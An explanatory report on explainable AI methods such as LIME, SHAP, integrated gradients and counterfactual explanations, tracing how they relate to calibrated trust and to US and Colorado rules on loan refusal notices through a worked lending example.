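# Causal models, feature attribution and counterfactual explanations as ways to build public trust in AI

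## What is being explained, to whom, and what trust means

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. It has grown alongside the use of AI in medical diagnosis, credit scoring and decisions about bail and parole, where a mistake can do serious harm and often nobody can follow how the system reaches its answer. Many researchers hope that explanations will give people reason to trust such systems, but others doubt that an explanation produced after the fact can do that. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a fair amount comes from people using "explanation" and "trust" to mean several different things.

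### Models, features and black boxes

In machine learning, a model is a rule for turning inputs into an output. A training procedure usually fits the rule to past data. For example, a lender might fit a model to the records of earlier borrowers and then use it to score new applicants. Each input, such as an applicant's income or a pixel in a scan, is called a feature.

Some models are simple enough for anyone to read, but a neural network is not. It passes its input through many layers of multiplication by learned weights, and a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretability. No person can trace that by hand, which makes the network a black-box model. Atf and Lewis, writing in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, also apply the term to a function that its owner keeps secret. Such a function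 may be quite simple. Publishing a model would end the secrecy but would not make a complex model easier to follow.

Most of the methods in this report are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure explains the model after it is built, often by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. The alternative is to train only models simple enough to read directly.

A small example will serve throughout. A lender scores each applicant with the formula

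score = income + 2 × savings − 3 × debt,

with all amounts in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 50.

| | Points per thousand | This applicant | Average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1 | 40 | 50 |
| Savings | +2 | 5 | 10 |
| Debt | −3 | 10 | 5 |
| **Score** | | **20** | **55** |

The applicant scores 40 + 10 − 30 = 20, and the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant would have got it. This formula is far simpler than the models people need explained, which makes it useful as an example because anyone who can see it can check an explanation against it. The applicant receives only a letter of refusal and can't make that check, so even this simple model is a black box to them.

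A local explanation covers one decision, such as why this applicant scored 20, while a global explanation covers the whole model, or how this lender scores people. The formula itself is a complete global explanation. A local explanation can be accurate and still leave out most of the formula. An applicant who learns that debt lowered the score cannot tell from this that someone with an income of 45, no savings and no debt would also fail.

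### Three questions about one refusal

Feature attribution assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to one output, relative to a reference case called the baseline. For example, if the baseline is the average applicant and another applicant scores 35 points lower, the method might attribute 15 of those points to debt, 10 to income and 10 to savings.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome. With no debt, the applicant would have scored exactly 50 and got the loan. Savings of 20 or an income of 70 would also have been enough, so there are several true explanations and somebody has to choose which to give. When the explanation describes steps that the applicant can take, researchers call it recourse.

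Feature attribution attributes a 15-point reduction in the applicant's score to debt, but clearing the debt would add 30 points. Both numbers are correct. Attribution compares the applicant's debt with the average, which is 5 lower, while the 30-point figure compares it with zero, which is 10 lower. An applicant who read the attribution as a forecast would expect half the actual gain from clearing the debt.

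Causal modelling is used to work out what causes what. Its main tool, the structural causal model, is a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes. These equations can be used to compute the effect of an intervention, which means setting one variable from outside and letting everything that depends on it respond. If the applicant spends their entire savings of 5 on paying down the debt, debt falls to 5 but savings fall to zero, and the score rises only from 20 to 25. The link between savings and debt lies in the applicant's finances, not in the lender's formula, so a method that examines only the formula will miss it. Researchers also apply causal methods to the inside of a model, changing some internal part of a neural network to find out how that part affects the output.

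### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that other researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output.

The lender example shows how much an explanation's plausibility can differ from its accuracy. Suppose the lender writes that it refused the loan because the applicant has spent only eight months in their present job. Most applicants would probably accept this, since it sounds like something a careful lender would consider, but it is false because the formula doesn't include time in the job. If the lender instead wrote that every thousand of debt cancels three thousand of income, and that the applicant's ten years without a missed payment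 counted for nothing, the explanation would be accurate, but the applicant might well refuse to believe it.

A faithful explanation describes the model accurately, even if the model is wrong about the world. The second letter would be just as faithful if the lender's formula were hopeless at predicting who repays. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, also separates faithfulness from correctness, since a model can give a wrong answer along with a faithful account of how it got there. The worry is a convincing explanation that conceals a mistake, and the paper cites recent studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

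Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. The judge cannot catch the problem by reading the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to evaluate the explanation would not have needed it.

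An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do well with this system because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model decided. So neither user satisfaction nor user accuracy seems to be evidence of faithfulness.

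Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and each test rests on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (thesis, November 2026) still describes checking faithfulness as an open problem, since different tests can capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

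### Trust and what would justify it

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. This definition comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust in organisations, which *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes as a prominent basis for work on trust in AI. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) argues that there is no trust to measure when a person runs no risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task reveals little.

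In credit scoring, the loan officer risks lending to someone who will default, while the applicant risks being refused or overcharged for a loan they deserve. Each depends on the system for something different, which Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call the "contract". The officer might have excellent grounds for trusting the score to identify defaulters while the applicant has none for trusting it to be fair. Asking whether people trust an AI is therefore incomplete without specifying what they trust it to do.

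Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is the system's fitness to be depended on, and either can exist without the other. Reliance is how trust shows in behaviour, as when a loan officer lends to the people whom a score favours. It is an imperfect sign of trust, since the officer may follow the score only because the bank requires it.

Most researchers say they want calibrated trust, which is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. Visser and colleagues describe two ways trust can be miscalibrated. A loan officer who follows a mistaken score shows overtrust, and one who overrides a correct score shows disuse. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues give an example of how an explanation might help. A model answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, no better than a coin flip. An explanation then reveals that it does well on one kind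 of case and badly on another. The model's accuracy has not changed, but users now have good reason to follow it on the first kind and ignore it on the second.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues also care about where trust comes from. Suppose the officer trusts the score because the software looks polished, and the model underneath happens to be good. The officer's trust is at the right level only by luck, because it would stay the same if the bank put a worse model behind the same screen. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, and propose a test that measures people's trust before and after the model is made better or worse. Warranted trust should rise or fall with the model's quality. On this view, an explanation that leads people to distrust a bad model has succeeded.

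### The officer, the applicant and the public

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) objects to calling a system interpretable without saying for whom. It distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system and illustrates them with a loan application. The lender's staff fill two of the roles, operating the system and making the decisions. The applicant is subject to the decision, earlier applicants supplied the data, developers built the system, and regulators examine it.

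The professional who uses the system, here the loan officer, sees its scores repeatedly and can learn from experience when they are wrong. The officer mainly needs to know when to override them.

A person affected by an AI system's decision may encounter the system only once. According to Tomsett and colleagues, a loan applicant will want to know how to get a better score, and people in this position may also want to challenge the decision. These aims can conflict with those of the lender, who may fear that applicants will game a system they understand too well. Explanations have tended not to reach the people affected. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which drew on interviews with organisations, found that explanations of single decisions went mostly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to audit models before release. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study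 of what people without technical training want to know about systems that could affect them, argues that current explanations rarely meet their needs.

The public is not one of the six roles, nor one of the five classes of stakeholder (users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators) in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025). *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) treats it as a separate audience, made up of ordinary, fairly non-technical citizens who often encounter AI without noticing and could not examine every system that affects them even if they wanted to. Knowles and Richards write that such people "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". They cannot express distrust by declining the product, so reliance, which is sensible to measure in a loan officer, hardly applies to them. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public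 can only judge AI as an institution, by whether there seem to be rules and somebody with the power to enforce them. If they are right, an explanation that works on loan officers may do nothing for public trust.

### How explanation came to be tied to trust

People wanted AI to explain itself before neural networks became successful. Early AI systems reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them, as Gunning and Aha (2019) recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Users got little from these traces, which summarized a system's inner workings but didn't explain them in a way a person could use. The systems also coped poorly with the real world. The machine learning methods that replaced them performed much better but were much harder to understand.

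In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, an early and popular attribution method. They presented explanation as a way of "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively", so long as the explanations were faithful and intelligible. Visser and colleagues point out that the same paper also gives an example in which an explanation exposes a model that people should not trust.

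In August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, briefed prospective contractors on an explainable AI programme. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions a user would want to ask a system, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?" The programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. One of the eleven, at Charles River Analytics, worked on causal explanations. It added and removed concepts that a person would recognise, recorded the effect on a neural network, and built a causal model from the results.

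"Appropriately" is the important word in that aim. DARPA's evaluation plan separately measured whether users liked an explanation, whether they understood one decision or the model overall, whether they did their task better, and whether their trust was appropriate. The plan compared users who received explanations with users who received none. But DARPA designed the programme around users such as intelligence analysts sifting a system's recommendations and operators sending out autonomous vehicles, not around people affected by a decision, let alone the public.

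Much of the later literature uses the word "trust" less carefully. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found that they mentioned trust most often alongside transparency and explainability. The reviewed papers commonly assumed that these would "build trust" and rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate. Visser and colleagues call the assumption that explanations raise trust the "explainability-trust hypothesis". The evidence for it is mixed. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) puts the average correlation across 90 studies at about 0.2.

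## Feature attribution: the case for showing which inputs mattered

The case for feature attribution is that people can use what they already know to judge a model's reasons. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has flu. If the doctor can also see that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction, and that the absence of fatigue counted against it, the doctor can judge whether those grounds are sensible instead of just accepting or ignoring the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used this example in *Why Should I Trust You?* to introduce LIME, their method for listing the inputs that counted for and against a prediction.

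Ribeiro and colleagues considered two decisions, whether to act on a single prediction and whether to put a model into use at all. For the second, developers normally rely on accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples from the same collection that they kept back from training. But held-out examples share the quirks of the collection. The researchers trained a classifier to sort posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of the held-out posts right. LIME's explanations showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects from outside the collection, accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

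The researchers then removed many of the misleading words and trained a second version of the classifier, which did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the outside pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong version. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the right one when they saw explanations from both side by side. In a further test, workers marked words they thought the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds of this took each chain of workers about eleven minutes and produced a classifier that did much better on the outside pages.

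### The husky and the wolf

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it classified the animal as a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

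The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that most influenced the classifier's answer, and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators read the students' responses and decided by majority whether each student had identified snow as a factor in the classifier's answers.

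| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Here the explanations helped by lowering trust, but the evidence is fairly thin. Every student saw the photographs twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking again. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so we can't know from it whether the students would have kept their trust in a model that deserved it.

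### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. It is "model-agnostic" because it only needs to run the model, so it works on any model, including one whose owner keeps its workings secret.

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as super-pixels.
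2. Perturb the input by making thousands of variants, each with a random selection of the parts missing. A missing word is simply deleted text, and a missing patch is a grey one.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
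5. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted results, with a limit on how many parts it may use. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, if f is the model, g the linear stand-in, z a variant, z′ the record of which parts it contains and π(z) its weight, the last step looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g),

where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the husky photograph, greying out the snow would make the "wolf" output drop, while greying out the animal's ears would hardly change it, so the snow would get a large coefficient and the ears a small one. The grey patch serves as the baseline here. A coefficient measures the effect of having a part of the picture compared with having grey in its place.

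The idea behind the weights is that a complicated curve looks nearly straight close to any one point. A linear approximation that fits the whole model poorly may therefore fit it well near one case. To check this, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to models simple enough that they knew which features each prediction used, with a maximum of ten per prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features.

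They also acknowledged where the method would fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no combination of grey patches will reveal this, because the colour covers the whole image. And if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will represent it faithfully. The linear model then fits the variants badly, and the developer can measure the misfit and report it to the user.

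### Shapley values

LIME leaves several choices to whoever writes the software, especially how fast the weights fall off. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's designers had made these choices by rule of thumb. They looked for requirements that only one answer could meet, and found them in Lloyd Shapley's work on game theory from the early 1950s.

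Shapley's problem was how to divide a team's earnings among its members, given what every possible smaller group would have earned. His solution was to add the members one at a time, credit each with the change they bring, and average the credits over all possible orders, since a member's credit can depend on when they join. Lundberg and Lee give an example with a sickness score, which is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, if the fever comes first, it adds 5 and the cough then subtracts 3. If the cough comes first, it adds 5 and the fever subtracts 3. Each symptom therefore gets an average credit of (5 − 3) / 2 = 1, and the two credits add up to the score of 2.

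For n players, with v(S) standing for what a group S earns, the credit due to player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change that i brings to the group. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since those members can arrive in |S|! orders and the remaining players in (n − |S| − 1)!.

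Averaging over orders may sound like just another rule of thumb, but four requirements force it:

- The credits add up to what the whole team earns (efficiency).
- Two players who always bring the same change get the same credit (symmetry).
- A player who never changes anything gets nothing (the dummy property).
- If the team plays two games, each player's credit for the pair is the sum of their credits for each (additivity).

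The reason is that we can break any game into simpler ones, one for each possible group, in which a fixed amount appears only when the whole group is present. Players outside the group get nothing, by the dummy property. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the amount equally. By additivity, each player's share of the original game is the sum of its shares in the simple games, so only one division is possible. In the sickness score, fever alone is worth 5 and cough alone is worth 5, so the pair must be worth −8 for the total to be 2. The symptoms split the −8 equally, so each gets 5 − 4 = 1, as before.

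### From games to predictions

SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee built on this, treats the features as players and the model's output as the earnings. A model usually can't run with some of its inputs missing, so they define v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. This is the average prediction, which serves as the baseline, when no features are known, and the actual output when all of them are.

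Calculating this average properly requires accounting for correlations between features, such as the tendency of people with high incomes to have more savings. Many implementations instead treat the features as independent and fill in the unknown ones with values drawn from the whole dataset. Some researchers would rather use causal knowledge to decide how to fill them in, an approach covered in later sections.

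Lundberg and Lee restate Shapley's requirements for models. Local accuracy means that the baseline and the attributions add up to the output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that a feature's attribution must not fall if a developer changes the model so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. They prove that, among methods that give a baseline plus one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME and five other methods they examined have this form, so wherever LIME's attributions differ from Shapley values, it must violate local accuracy or consistency. Consistency seems to me to matter most for trust. Without it, a lender could make its score depend more heavily on debt and see the attribution to debt shrink.

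For a linear model with independent features, the calculation simplifies to multiplying each feature's weight by its distance from the average. This gives the attributions for the refused loan applicant.

| | Applicant | Average | Difference | Points per thousand | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | −10 | +1 | −10 |
| Savings | 5 | 10 | −5 | +2 | −10 |
| Debt | 10 | 5 | +5 | −3 | −15 |
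| **Total** | | | | | **−35** |

The total is the gap between the applicant's score and the average applicant's, 20 − 55 = −35. The order of the features doesn't matter here, because the lender's formula just adds them up.

The attributions depend on the baseline. If we compare the same applicant with a blank application, with no income, savings or debt, the attributions become +40, +10 and −30, which add up to 20. Income, which previously hurt the applicant, is now the main thing in their favour. Both lists satisfy every requirement, because the uniqueness proof only applies once somebody has decided what a missing feature stands for.

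A second practical difficulty is the number of groups. Three features form 8 groups, but 30 features form more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's way round this, Kernel SHAP, turns out to be LIME with different settings. It drops the complexity penalty and gives a variant that keeps s of the M features the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of groups of that size. With those weights, the linear fit returns the Shapley values, and a sample of the groups gives a good approximation. The largest weights go to variants that keep nearly all the features or hardly any, whereas LIME's weights shrink steadily with distance.

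Lundberg and Lee also asked crowd workers to divide the credit in two small problems. One, with 30 participants, was the sickness score. In the other, with 52 participants, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer. Shapley's formula gives them $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. This is somewhat better evidence than a finding that people like an explanation, because the participants knew the rule they were explaining. But the rules had only two or three inputs, and it is hard to say how people would divide credit among the thousands of inputs to a network.

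### Gradients and what they miss

Images have so many inputs that testing combinations of them is slow. Neural networks allow a shortcut, because the software that trains them already computes gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to produce saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that matter most to a given class, such as "dog".

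A plain gradient has no baseline. It describes the slope at the input, which can be misleading when the model has levelled off. Suppose the lender counts savings only up to 20 thousand, and an applicant has 30 thousand. Slightly more or less in savings would not change the score, so the gradient is zero. Yet the applicant's savings have added 40 points compared with having none.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by bringing in a baseline. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

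IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα.

Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the applicant with savings of 30 and a baseline of zero, the gradient is 2 along the first two thirds of the line and 0 after that. The average gradient is 4/3, and 30 × 4/3 = 40, the correct attribution. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. On the lender's original formula, with the average applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients give −10, −10 and −15, the same as SHAP. For most networks, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

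Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for photographs, and for text they replace each word's numerical code with zeros. They advise using a baseline that gets a score near zero and carries no signal, so that the attributions describe the input alone. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets no attribution, even if it is part of a black dog, because the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline.

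Integrated gradients are also supposed to be the only method that meets certain requirements, but this has been harder to establish. Suppose a lender scores a couple on the smaller of their two incomes, which are 1 and 3. Measured from zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the income of 1, because it determines the score at every point on the straight line from zero to the actual incomes. Shapley's method gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four sets of requirements that do single out the method. A reader who finds Shapley's requirements just as reasonable must still choose between two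 different answers.

### Heat maps on images

Colouring each pixel by its attribution produces a heat map. Sundararajan and colleagues made such maps for a network that grades eye disease in diabetic patients from photographs of the retina. The attributions fell on a few spots that looked like lesions. They were positive around the edge of each spot and negative inside, which suggests that the network was responding to the boundaries. The researchers expected that eye specialists could use the maps to build trust in the network and to decide borderline cases.

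Pixel-by-pixel maps tend to be speckled, and some kinds look almost the same whether they are made for the cat in a picture or the dog. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents coarser maps that do separate the two. The method works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector in the last convolutional layer produces a rough grid, 14 by 14 in two widely used networks, that records where it responded. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the "dog" score over each grid to find how much that detector matters to "dog". It then adds the grids together, weighted by those averages, discards negative values, and stretches the result over the photograph. Like plain gradients, Grad-CAM uses no baseline, so the values in its map do not add up to any difference in output.

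Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether a sharpened version of these maps helps people decide which model to trust. They compared two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using only images that both had labelled correctly, so that the 54 crowd workers had to judge the networks by their maps. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where 1 meant that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable and 2 clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with the new maps and 1.00 with maps from an older gradient method. The workers could therefore recognise the better network with the new maps, and only somewhat less well with the older ones.

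Their other example resembles the husky experiment, except that nobody planted the flaw. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on held-out pictures but was only 82% accurate on a separate test set. Heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added more female doctors and male nurses, the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

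### What an attribution promises

An attribution is meant to give a short list of contributions, in terms that a person can compare with what they know. In SHAP and integrated gradients, the contributions are also meant to add up to the whole difference between the model's output and the baseline output. Impossibility theorems and several experiments, discussed in a later section, cast doubt on how far attributions for complex models achieve these aims. Even a perfect attribution would leave much unexplained, as advocates of the method mostly accept.

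Sundararajan and colleagues write that they have not addressed interactions between features or a network's logic. In the sickness score example, attributing 1 to the fever and 1 to the cough doesn't show that either symptom alone would have scored 5. An attribution to debt also doesn't show whether debt makes people default. Nor does it show the applicant what to do next, as in the earlier example of clearing the debt.

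### Refusal letters

Feature attribution is particularly useful to lenders in the United States, because the law requires them to give reasons for a refusal but not much more. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal, in a letter that lawyers call an adverse action notice. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and it is not enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

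The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness looks unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough.

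A lender can write a letter of this kind by sorting the attributions and listing the few most negative. The commentary describes a simple version of the calculation. For each factor, the lender may compare the applicant's points with the average among all applicants, then report the factors with the largest shortfalls. In the lending example, the shortfalls are 15 for debt and 10 each for income and savings, which are the SHAP values with the sign reversed.

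The commentary also allows lenders to compare the applicant with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose these people have an average income of 50, savings of 12 and debt of 8, which gives exactly 50 points. Our applicant's shortfalls are now 14 for savings, 10 for income and 6 for debt. Debt has dropped from first place to last, and the lender could lawfully use either ranking. This hardly matters with three factors, since the letter can list them all, but with a hundred factors the choice of comparison group could determine which four the letter lists.

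A traditional scorecard awards separate points for each factor, so the shortfalls are easy to read off. A black-box model does not, but Shapley values provide a substitute. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons for a notice by their Shapley contributions. They read both the regulation and the purpose of the underlying legislation as requiring faithful reasons, but point out that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the legal setting justifies some of the bank's choices and leaves others open.

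### The rules in late 2026

There is now less federal guidance on how these requirements apply to AI. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on adverse action notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, but it withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final". The regulation and its commentary remain, so lenders must still give applicants accurate and specific reasons, whatever kind of model they use.

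Bank supervisors have sent mixed signals about AI. In June 2026, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were asking banks hard questions about AI. A month later, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, Michelle Bowman, argued that AI can widen access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology, according to *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026).

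By November the Federal Reserve was warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports. An attribution can show that rental history lowered a score, but it would take other evidence to show that rental history was standing in for race. The OCC is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' AI. The campaign group Better Markets complains that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

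Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further than the federal rules. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, writes that banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a request for human review. A list of the four inputs that contributed most to a refusal would not satisfy the duty to show all the data, since an applicant might find an error in the input that ranked fifth.

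## Counterfactual explanations: the case for showing what would have changed the outcome

An applicant who receives a list of reasons for a refusal learns which inputs counted against them, but not how different those inputs would have had to be. If debt is on the list, they can't tell whether paying off a tenth of it would have been enough, or whether even paying off all of it would. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people this information. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

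Wachter and colleagues were writing shortly before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, took effect. Lawyers were arguing over whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it did not, and they doubted that a right to see a model's internal logic would help most people anyway. Companies want to keep their models secret, and even the small neural network they trained as a demonstration had 941 weights. So they started from three aims a person might have in seeking an explanation: understanding the decision, contesting it, and getting a different decision next time.

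In the lending example, one sentence could serve all three purposes. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that savings of 20 thousand would have been enough. Without seeing the formula, the applicant now knows that the decision depended on savings. If they actually have 25 thousand and the lender recorded 5 thousand, they know that this mistake was the reason they were refused, without having to check every other record the lender holds. If the record is right, they know how much to save before reapplying.

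The lender can also easily check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered application. Advocates call counterfactuals truthful by construction because they report the model's actual output, whereas LIME's coefficients come from a simpler model that approximates the original.

Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to provide counterfactual explanations to anyone who asked, whether the decision was good or bad and whether or not a human helped make it. They hoped this would help build trust between companies and the people whose data those companies use, but they didn't test whether it would.

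### Why this rather than that

Another argument comes from psychology. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. According to *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024), people answer such questions by imagining a scenario in which some key cause was different, comparing it with what happened, and concentrating on the factors that made the difference. Researchers call the result a contrastive explanation.

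The refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it. A feature attribution that uses the average applicant as its baseline explains why this applicant scored 35 points below average, which is a slightly different question. The average applicant scores 55, five points more than approval requires, so this applicant is only 30 points short of the loan. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have made up those 30 points.

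This is a good reason to expect that people will find counterfactuals natural, but a weaker reason to expect that they will be satisfied with the one they get. A refused applicant differs from the approved ones in many ways, and the contrast alone doesn't determine which difference to mention. Wachter and colleagues refer readers to the philosopher Peter Lipton's work on contrastive explanation for help with that choice. They started from another idea in philosophy, the "closest possible world", which is the world that differs least from the actual one while still producing the desired outcome.

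### Searching for the nearest case

To compute a counterfactual, a program looks for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

- x is the actual input, here an income of 40, savings of 5 and debt of 10, and x′ is the altered input.
- f is the model, so f(x′) is the score for the altered input.
- y′ is the desired output, a score of 50.
- (f(x′) − y′)² is a penalty for missing that score, which falls to zero when x′ reaches it.
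- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs.
- λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the distance.

Software for training a neural network keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct. The same software can search for a counterfactual by adjusting the data instead of the weights. The lender runs the search, and the applicant sees only the result.

Suppose that distance is the total change in thousands. With λ at 0.01, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best compromise only lowers the debt to about 5.6, for a score of 33.3. The score rises to 48.3 with λ at 0.1 and to 49.8 with λ at 1. The program keeps increasing λ until the score is close enough to 50. It also repeats the search from several random starting points, because a search can get stuck at an answer that is better than those nearby but worse than the best one further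 away.

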